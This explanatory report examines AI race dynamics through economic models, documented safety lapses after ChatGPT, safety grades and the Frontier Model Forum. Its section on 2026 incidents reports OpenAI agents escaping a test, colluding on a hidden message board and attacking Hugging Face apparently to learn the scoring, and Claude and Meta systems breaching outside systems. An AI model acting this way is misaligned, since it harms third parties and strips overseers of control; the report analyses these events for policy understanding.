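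In later work on the same model, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) lets two developers voluntarily agree to work safely and penalizes a developer that breaks the agreement. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a summary of this research, compares this with punishing all unsafe work. Both approaches reduce carelessness in the middle range, but punishing all unsafe work also suppresses useful innovation where the risk is low. The result supports the kind of voluntary cooperation that Principle 5 calls for, provided that someone can impose the penalty, which the Partnership on AI could not do.

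### Three developers and a shared danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the present race quantitatively over a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers chooses a fixed share of its computing power to put into capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. Computing power doubles every six months.

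Safety research takes time to build up knowledge, so developers in this model who hurry reach dangerous capabilities before they have learned enough to control them. They do not cut corners in the usual sense, because the safety share never changes.

Rival developers hurry for two reasons. First, a developer that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize. One that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins it with a probability of 55%, compared with one third if all three were level. Second, a catastrophe at any of the three destroys what all of them have built, but each counts only the harm to itself. A developer that speeds up therefore gets all the benefit of its speed but bears only a third of the added danger.

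Gan measures both forces by how much a further month of delay must improve safety before a developer accepts it. If one rule set the same research share for all three developers, the delay would be worthwhile as long as it reduced the total hazard by more than 0.25% (0.0025 on Gan's scale for adding up danger over time). This threshold reflects only the cost of waiting a month for the money. A racing developer demands a reduction of 8.3%, about 33 times as much. The cost of waiting accounts for 0.25 points of this, the uncounted danger to others for 0.5, and the contest for the prize for the remaining 7.5.

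| Case | Computing power for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 75% |
| A common rule sets the best pace for all three | 0.06% | 5.8% |
| A common rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| One developer adopts the 0.06% share alone | 35% at its rivals | 57% |

The racing developers get through the takeoff period in 18 months, and the common rule stretches it to 69. A research share of 0.06% still allows some progress because computing power grows nearly 3,000-fold in 69 months, so by the end that share is larger than all the computing power the developer had at the start. Even so, progress under the rule is very slow for more than five years. The version with a 12-month limit is closer to what governments or companies might accept, but it leaves the risk at 47%.

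One developer's restraint achieves only 27% of what the same restraint achieves when it binds everyone. The two rivals slow down somewhat, from 50% to 35%, but they still create most of the danger. When one developer slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down a little if the prize is large compared with what each developer keeps anyway, but speed up if it is small. Gan's assumed prize lies exactly on the boundary, where rivals respond only to large slowdowns.

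A voluntary pledge by all three developers to keep to the slow pace would not hold either. At that pace, another month of delay reduces the hazard by only 0.25%, far less than the 8.3% a racing developer would need to accept the delay, so each would gain by speeding up again, secretly or openly.

Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that leading AI companies signed in September 2026. In the model, the accord does not slow the race because it sets no limit on pace. Each company still chooses its own research share and gains as much as before from speeding up.

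The audits could still lead companies to do more safety work. If all three developers raised their safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk from racing would fall from 75% to 53.6%. That figure assumes they treat the added safety as a reason to go faster and raise capability research from 50% to 75%, using all their remaining computing power. The risk would fall further if they did not. Combining the higher safety share with a common rule on pace would reduce it to 4.1%. In the terms of the Race Avoidance Principle, higher shared standards remove about 21 points of risk on their own, and a joint limit on pace removes about 69. This is a weak result for the accord as a way to slow the race, but 21 points would be a large gain from any safety policy. Gan's model cannot be used to predict whether the audits would produce that much extra safety work.

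Gan found one other way to slow developers down. If every developer immediately published all its findings on capabilities, nobody could get ahead and the race would end. Each developer's research would also advance the others' work, so each would take the full danger into account. This is a serious counterargument to the worry that the culture of open research in Principle 4 would speed up the race, but it requires complete and immediate publication. If developers publish late or keep some results private, the reward for being ahead returns, and foreign competitors can read whatever is published.

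### What Gan assumed

The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, and Gan calls them illustrative. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, and adjusted the strength of the contest until the model produced that figure. The prize's share of the total value at stake, one half, is another assumption. None of these figures is a finding, so the model cannot confirm that a race is this fast or this dangerous. Its results are comparisons, which show how much slower and safer the same developers would be under a different arrangement.

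The benefit of a common rule depends heavily on the assumed danger. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. This is still a large improvement, but the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Gan mentions surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk from AI at 5 to 10%, and argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher.

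The fit fails if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%. Impatience and the danger to others that developers don't count are then enough to push them beyond the assumed research share, so no contest strength makes them choose it. The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. Each month near the end is then so dangerous that rushing through avoids a lot of exposure, and a developer does better by going either very slowly or as fast as it can. If the contest keeps its original strength in these short periods, developers go as fast as they can.

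The payoffs also leave out income from customers during the takeoff period, so five years of delay cost Gan's developers less than they would cost a real company with investors and bills to pay. Including that income might make a slow common rule less attractive to the industry. The payoffs leave out harm to the public as well, and including it would make the rule more attractive to everyone else.

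### Rivals who can watch each other

In Gan's model, developers choose a pace once and keep it. Real companies can see what their rivals release and change course, which gives them a way to enforce restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than full speed. As long as neither firm gets ahead of it, there is no risk of disaster. Once either does, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

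"Pacing" in this model means that the firms advance together, no faster than safety knowledge. Whether profit-seeking firms do this without a government depends on how dangerous it is to race:

- At low risk, they race, and no stable arrangement keeps them at the safe pace.
- At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are stable. Each firm races if it expects the other to race, and holds back if it expects the other to hold back.
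- At high risk, pacing is stable and an all-out race is not, because even a firm whose rival never slows down gains by holding back for a while.

Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of a race in one number, the effective hazard. Pacing becomes possible when this number reaches (1 − g)(α − β), and racing stops being stable above (1 − g)α. Here α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. In one of their examples α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. With an effective hazard of 0.9, the firms could either pace or race. Faster safety research favours restraint by lowering both boundaries, but it never entirely removes the possibility of a race.

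In the intermediate range, a leader cannot start cooperation just by holding back first. In the same numerical example, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if the rival races throughout. It would earn 0.3448 by racing from the start, about 1.5% more, so restraint is a mistake if the rival races. If the rival also holds back, both firms do better than in a race. A common culture or a public promise could do the most good in this range, because the firms already have a reason to cooperate and lack only the confidence that the other will.

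Fudenberg and Koh also considered firms that develop models internally and release them later, which lets a firm exceed the agreed pace and build up a lead before anyone notices. Suppose the safe pace is half of full speed and rivals learn of new capabilities after six months. A firm that cheats can then gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. At high risk, firms can keep to the agreed pace however long detection takes. At intermediate risk, they can do so only if detection is quick enough, and at low risk they can't do so at all. In all these cases, the firms may race if each expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could let an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal work, so that rivals would learn of a breach sooner.

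This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other's capabilities. The two models differ in whether teams can respond to what they learn. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only push them to take more risks. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a breach by racing, so they need to know when one has happened. Frontier developers release new models again and again, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better for now. It would fit less well if progress became so fast that a single lead decided the race. Askell and colleagues warned that rapid progress could turn a repeated game into a single round, in which developers have less reason to cooperate.

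The same difference explains why a pledge on speed fails in Gan's model and can succeed in Fudenberg and Koh's. Gan's developers cannot respond to a breach, so a pledge holds only if some authority enforces it. If firms can see and respond to each other's moves, the threat of a renewed race may be enough, provided that the race would endanger the firms themselves and that they can detect cheating quickly. However, Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, and a threat to race would probably be harder to manage among five or six.

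### More firms in the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed and the risk of a catastrophe rises.

They also found that each firm can expect to gain on average from the arrival of AGI only if the industry is below a critical size. Above that size, each firm expects to lose, but they race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. On this account, an executive can sincerely warn that AI may be disastrous and still spend billions on building it. The executive may also ask for regulation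 out of self-interest, because a rule that binds every firm eases the pressure to keep up.

The critical size matters for policy because it determines how extra resources affect safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. If there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they put some of the extra resources into safety, but if there are many, it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore help or harm, depending on the number of developers.

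Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about promises by a single firm. If one firm can credibly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors slow down too, and all may end up better off. A promise such as OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause can slow rivals only if they believe it.

Adding competitors does not increase the danger in every model. In Polborn's (2025) model, the step from one competitor to two creates the danger, and further competitors make everyone less reckless. How reckless they can be depends only on the most reckless among them. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition can also make firms too slow. A firm may wait for a rival to try a risky technology first, so that it can learn from the result without taking the risk itself. They found a race to the bottom more likely when early entry brings a large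 advantage and when the firms use similar technology.

These disagreements make it hard to recommend mergers as a safety measure. Armstrong and colleagues, Gan, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues mostly find that fewer competitors are safer, but each found conditions that change or complicate the result. The case for reducing the gap between winning and losing is much stronger. A smaller gap makes competitors more careful in Armstrong's model, in Gan's, and in the analysis by Askell and colleagues. It lowers enmity in the first, weakens the contest in the second, and reduces exposure and advantage, two of the five factors in the third.

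### From models to companies

In all of the models, a dangerous race can arise without a malicious or careless developer, as long as safety takes time and losing is bad. In most of them, restraint also seems to work much better when every firm practises it than when only one does. This supports the basic idea of Principle 5, that developers have to deal with corner-cutting together. There is less support for the hope that goodwill is enough, because in most of the models cooperation lasts only if breaches are visible and leave the offender worse off.

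No one has measured the quantities these results depend on, such as how much OpenAI minds losing to Google, or how much a month's lead improves a real company's chances of dominating the market. If customers switch freely between models, the prize for being first may be small, and the pressure to cut corners would be small too. But if the first company to automate its own research could leave all others behind, the prize might be larger than in any of these models.

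The models also treat each company as a single decision-maker with one aim. A real company has researchers who want longer tests, managers who have promised a launch date and investors who want growth. Its conduct can change when a different group wins the internal argument, even if the competition stays the same. The models simplify safety too, by treating it as a single quantity, but a company may add tests for biological weapons in the same month that it shortens tests for deception.

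For these reasons, the models cannot show whether a particular company has cut corners. A developer that tests its new AI system for two weeks instead of six may have cut testing short under pressure from a rival, or it may have found a faster way to run the same tests. Only evidence about the tests themselves can show which happened.

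## Did developers cut corners on safety after ChatGPT?

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several developers shortened their safety tests or published safety reports late, and Microsoft skipped a review it had agreed to. In the same years, developers also held some models back for months and adopted safety practices that hardly existed in 2017. The lapses are easier to establish than their cause, because a company may cut corners to beat a rival or to earn revenue sooner, or may simply make a mistake.

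### The race that began in November 2022

The race that GoodAI had expected around 2032 began about ten years earlier, when OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" on 30 November 2022. A million people signed up within five days.

Rivalry had already influenced the timing of ChatGPT's release. *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (Hao and Warzel, 2023) reported that staff heard rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic, and that OpenAI's leaders then told them to launch one within weeks. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but had put off releasing it and used it for safety research instead, as it explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023).

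Google had a system comparable to ChatGPT, called LaMDA, but had offered the public only a limited trial. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the company had to move more cautiously than a start-up because it had more reputation to lose, CNBC reported. That caution soon weakened. *A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business* (Grant and Metz, 2022) reported that management had declared a "code red" and moved teams onto AI products. In January, *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I. Fight* (Grant, 2023) described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept and create a "green lane" for faster approval from the employees who reviewed products for fairness and ethics. Companies seldom put in writing that they will take more risk, and Google did so weeks after ChatGPT's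 launch.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented its own. Bard's promotional material contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value when the mistake came out. A more serious allegation concerns the weeks before Bard opened to the public on 21 March. *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (Grant and Weise, 2023) reported that two Google reviewers recommended against the launch because the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements, and that their director, Jen Gennai, then changed their document. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Alba and Love, 2023) reported that one employee had found Bard giving scuba-diving advice that could have killed a diver.

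Gennai said that she had corrected wrong assumptions in the document and added further risks, and that the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead. Overruling a reviewer is not corner-cutting in itself, since somebody has to make the final decision on a launch. But if she removed their recommendation before senior managers saw it, as the reviewers' account implies, she weakened the check that Google had set up.

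Microsoft was open about competing. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, said at the launch of the new Bing on 7 February that "the race starts today". He told *The Verge* that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. Within days the Bing chatbot was insulting and threatening some of its users. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023) describes how it told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and on 17 February it capped conversations at five questions. A longer private trial would probably have exposed this fault. In an internal email that Grant and Weise quoted, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later.

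The clearest breach came before ChatGPT's launch. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before their public release. In *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024), Roose reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. The breach is unusually clear because both companies had agreed to the review and Microsoft admitted skipping it. It is weaker evidence of racing, because the tests took place in 2022 and neither Kokotajlo nor Microsoft named a competitor as the reason for them.

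### Testing in days instead of months

In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o. Its recently adopted safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, required it to test new models for dangerous capabilities. In *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*, Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024) reported that the safety team came under pressure to finish these tests within a week. The company had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the testing team confirmed that time was short and said that OpenAI was rethinking its approach. A spokeswoman replied that the company "didn't cut corners" on its safety process, although the launch was stressful for staff.

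*Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (Seetharaman, 2024) put the testing time for GPT-4o at nine days and reported that executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference. The model came out on 13 May, the day before the conference opened. Safety staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. According to Seetharaman's sources, an analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion, meaning the ability to change people's minds. OpenAI's report, published that August, rated persuasion as a medium risk, which the framework allowed.

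OpenAI ran the required tests on GPT-4o but is accused of leaving too little time to do them well. The evidence is relatively good for this subject because there was a written standard, people close to the tests described the pressure, and OpenAI launched the model one day before a rival's event.

A year later the complaints were broader. For *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, Criddle (2025) spoke to eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Criddle's sources blamed competitive pressure, and one of them called the haste reckless. METR, which also tested o3, wrote that it had done its evaluation in a "relatively short time". OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

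No rule fixed how long the tests should take, so they can only be judged against OpenAI's earlier practice. OpenAI's reply is partly persuasive, because a set of questions that experts once put to a model by hand may now run overnight. But automation doesn't help much with dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, one of its testers told Criddle, so testers with only a week would have missed them.

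### Late and missing safety reports

Developers normally release a new model with a report, called a system card or model card, that describes the tests and their results. In 2023, leading companies promised the White House that they would publish such reports for significant new models. Outsiders depend on these reports because, without one, they cannot tell whether a developer tested a model briefly or not at all.

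In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who criticised companies for using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish. They added that other companies had published reports months late or not at all. OpenAI's explanation may have been accurate, since it released the more capable o3 the same week. But the case also shows how a company can avoid publishing a safety report by deciding which of its products need one.

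Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. Google had given the same reason for Bard two years earlier. But people were already using the model, and calling it experimental did not reduce any risk to them. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its public commitments, which the company denied.

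xAI went further. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no safety report and published one about six weeks later. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the launch reckless and a break with the practice of other major developers, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI also criticised it. Both worked for competitors, but their complaint was easy to check. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, denied that the company had skipped tests for dangerous capabilities. The lapse that outsiders could confirm was therefore one of disclosure.

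The trend seems to go beyond these three companies. Frontier laboratories "are disclosing less", according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. Competition might explain this, because staff who would write a company's report may already be working on its next launch, or the company may not want rivals to read about its methods. However, nobody involved in the three cases has said that a competitor was the reason, and a company can also neglect its paperwork simply because nobody penalises it for doing so.

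### Safety staff who resigned

Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, the month of the GPT-4o launch. He had co-led the team that worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised that team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Kahn reported in *Fortune* that, according to people familiar with the team, it never received anything close to that share. Leike later joined Anthropic, a competitor, but he had already made his criticism by then.

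Steven Adler, who left OpenAI later that year, described a race to the bottom that pushes even responsible labs to go faster. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned within a week in February 2026 and publicly warned of the risks.

David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, resigned in October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security. In an NPR interview, Robinson called the company's culture "broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). He objected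 to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response, which the company calls "iterative deployment", but he did not accuse it of skipping a particular test. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as arguing that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

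A researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic said that competition for technological leadership was overriding safety there and at its rivals, and that the companies were gambling with everyone's lives, according to a Chinese news agency report, 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026). The criticism matters because Anthropic was founded by people who thought OpenAI was too careless, and outside experts usually rate Anthropic as the most careful developer.

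People who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, because those who consider the tests adequate stay and rarely write publicly about them. But former employees know things that outsiders cannot see, and Robinson's former job makes it hard to dismiss him as uninformed. Former employees' accounts are better evidence of how the work felt than of whether a given launch fell below a standard.

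### The warnings of 2026 and the attack on Hugging Face

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 29 September 2026; also carried by Business Standard) reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the company's systems attacked another company. They were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during capability tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the two employees, OpenAI added no security protocols. The newspaper's reporters had seen the messages.

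In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed to be isolated had communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

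OpenAI can't easily claim it didn't know about the general danger, because the emails show that employees had told its executives the monitoring was poor. It is less certain that better monitoring would have stopped this attack. The employees may have had other tests in mind, and they could have been right about the monitoring in general without predicting this attack. Still, monitoring is meant to catch events like hundreds of agents exchanging messages over a forbidden channel. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

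The standard in this case was the professional judgement of two employees, not a published rule, but outside experts had come to a similar view. In the same month as the attack, the Future of Life Institute published a recommendation that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using models internally before that use became widespread.

The executives spoke of releasing on time, and the published parts of the exchange mention no competitor. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the AI security company Abundant Security, judging from outside, said that OpenAI's security was what one would expect of a laboratory that had grown very fast and cared more about beating competitors than about protecting its own infrastructure. His comment appears in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report. In the same summary, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri says that the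 company takes every safety report seriously and has slowed some of its AI development, but needs to improve faster.

Anthropic also reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed a similar incident, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. All these companies may have been hurrying, or containing such capable agents may be a new technical problem that a slow and careful laboratory would have struggled with too. OpenAI had the most incidents, more than a dozen, and some of the worst, according to the experts. That counts somewhat against the idea that every developer faced the same problem and handled it equally well.

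### Models that developers held back

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and released it on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reports eight months of safety research, risk assessment and improvement. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts try to make the model misbehave, and it asked forecasters how the launch might speed up the race. They predicted that a further delay of six months and quieter publicity would both reduce that effect. OpenAI didn't wait the extra six months, but the time it did take is strong evidence that not every release after ChatGPT was rushed. However, Microsoft had been running Bing on a version of GPT-4 since February, five weeks before OpenAI released the model to its own customers.

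Anthropic held back Claude in 2022 because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It probably gave up a great deal by doing so, since ChatGPT became the best-known product. Anthropic released Claude on the same day as GPT-4, when, according to Anthropic, the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. It did show restraint, but only until rivals had released similar systems, and this did not prevent the race. Gan's model predicts roughly this outcome when a single developer slows down.

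By 2026 developers had more concrete reasons to wait. Anthropic's Mythos system could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, and it discovered thousands of them across almost every major operating system and browser. Some runs cost less than $50. Anthropic kept models of this class from the general public until June 2026, when it released Fable 5 with added safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request before opening it to everyone on 9 July. Only the first delay is evidence of voluntary restraint, but the other two show that a government can slow two competitors at nearly the same time.

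After the attacks on Hugging Face and others, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Altman also delayed the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". A company that cared only about winning would hardly have taken such costly steps. But OpenAI took them after an accident that had drawn worldwide attention, whereas the two employees had asked for precautions beforehand.

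Developers also take many safety measures that almost none of them took when the Race Avoidance Principle was written. They test whether models can help with biological weapons, pay outsiders to find flaws and give independent evaluators access before a launch. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents of troubling model behaviour under a new reporting framework, according to The New York Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). Governments have set up safety institutes as well. Safety work has grown enormously since 2017, but the systems have also become far more dangerous, and Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) concluded that the growth of such work was not keeping pace with the spread of AI. A developer can therefore do more testing every year and still do less than its newest model needs.

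### How the companies compare

Judging each company only by its own standards would favour those that promise least. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index partly corrects for this, because its reviewers grade every company on the same absolute scale. The latest edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies.

The Institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. They used published documents, news reports and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The Institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the domains. A score of 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C. The earlier scores in the table are from the Future of Life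 Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment, July 2026 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F | D |
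| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | D |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) | F | D- |

OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C, but its score fell by only 0.03 points, far too little to interpret. xAI's score fell by about half a point, which may partly reflect missing information instead of worse practice, because this was the first time xAI did not return the survey. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause at certain danger levels.

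The three companies at the top of the table have competed for the lead since 2023, so the grades don't fit the idea that the fiercest competitors were the least careful. One possible explanation is that a clear lead makes it easier to be careful, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. But leading companies also have more money and larger safety teams, and politicians and journalists watch them more closely. The grades don't show which of these causes matter.

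The Institute says it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true. A company with excellent documents and rushed tests could therefore outscore a careful one that publishes little. The evidence ends a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI's joint-best grade for risk assessment does not reflect the attack. Comparisons with earlier editions are approximate because this one has two new indicators and one new reviewer.

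The Institute, which called for a pause in 2023, is not neutral either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several reviewers are well known for their concerns about advanced AI. It also quoted Mistral's objection that the method penalises developers who publish their models' weights (the numbers that make a model work) and let customers add their own safeguards. The objection may explain part of Mistral's grade, but it does not explain why the company has published no safety framework.

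A more basic limit for judging corner-cutting is that the Index measures how much safety work a company can show at one date. It does not record decisions such as giving a team one week when it asked for six. The Future of Life Institute hopes to change such decisions. According to its two-page summary, *AI Safety Index* (2026), publishing comparable grades creates reputational pressure that may offset the commercial reward for neglecting safety.

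### Racing, haste, error or disagreement?

Competition caused a company's safety lapse only if the company would have been more careful had its rivals been further behind. No one can observe what companies would have done in 2023 without ChatGPT, so the evidence has to be indirect.

Launch dates can help show whether companies were racing. Google announced Bard one day before Microsoft's event, and OpenAI released GPT-4o one day before Google's. Seetharaman's sources said OpenAI's timing was intentional. A company that only wanted revenue would also want to launch early, but it would have no special reason to choose the day before a rival's conference. Internal documents written at the time are better evidence, because nobody had yet had a chance to revise the stated motive. Google's plan to "recalibrate" its risks and Schillace's email at Microsoft are documents of this kind, and because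 of them the case for racing is strongest for early 2023.

Developers may also rush for reasons other than competition, such as a sales plan, a promise to investors or a manager's pride. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding in September 2026, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and its investors would presumably press for new products even if it had no competitors. In practice, competitive and other motives are hard to separate because the valuation depends on staying ahead. The executives' reply to the two worried employees is consistent with either. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know who set the release date and whether it moved when a competitor's did.

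A company that makes an error, rather than cutting corners deliberately, normally corrects it once someone points it out. Microsoft capped Bing's conversations within days, which suggests that it had not foreseen the problem. OpenAI's executives received a warning about monitoring and, according to the employees, changed nothing, so their choice was not an oversight, though it may have been wrong.

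Honest disagreement is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. OpenAI has argued for years that releasing systems step by step lets society find their faults while these are still small. Robinson thinks this stops working when a single failure can do great harm. Both views are reasonable, and OpenAI's predates the race with Google, so it can't be only an excuse for hurrying, though it is convenient for a company with products to sell. If OpenAI also released early when no competitor was near, it probably believed its own argument. But it tested GPT-4 for eight months while it was ahead and GPT-4o for nine days when Google was about to present, and pressure is the better explanation for that difference. OpenAI would answer that GPT-4o was a smaller step and that its tests had improved.

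In the summer of 2026, the government's restrictions briefly kept both Anthropic and OpenAI from a full release, which created a rare natural experiment. If either company used the delay to run tests it had previously dropped for lack of time, competition had probably been the constraint. Outsiders could judge this from test plans that showed how many days the safety team first asked for, how many it got and why the two differed, but developers do not normally publish such plans.

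## What do rival developers share through the Frontier Model Forum?

Since March 2025, six large developers have had a private channel for warning one another about dangers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that also publishes guidance and pays for safety research. The Forum has done much more to help developers share information than to create shared standards. None of its three mandates (best practices, safety science and information sharing) covers a joint limit on the pace of AI development.

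### Members, money and control

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*. The Forum listed the same six members in May 2026, and there was no sign of a new member by November. All six are American. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not members.

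The Forum therefore leaves out the companies that most need its warnings. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, the four Forum members graded took the top four places, and the five other companies all scored D- or F. The Forum can't take much credit for its members' higher grades, because it admits only companies that already have a record of safety work. It is unclear whether xAI never applied or the members turned it away. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026, so it does not refuse every joint undertaking.

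The Frontier Model Forum is small. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its revenue as $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If all the 2025 revenue came from the six members, they paid about $500,000 each on average. Administration accounted for 35 to 42% of spending in the two years, and programmes for most of the rest. Chris Meserole is the executive director, and the Forum relies on experts from the member companies for much of its technical work.

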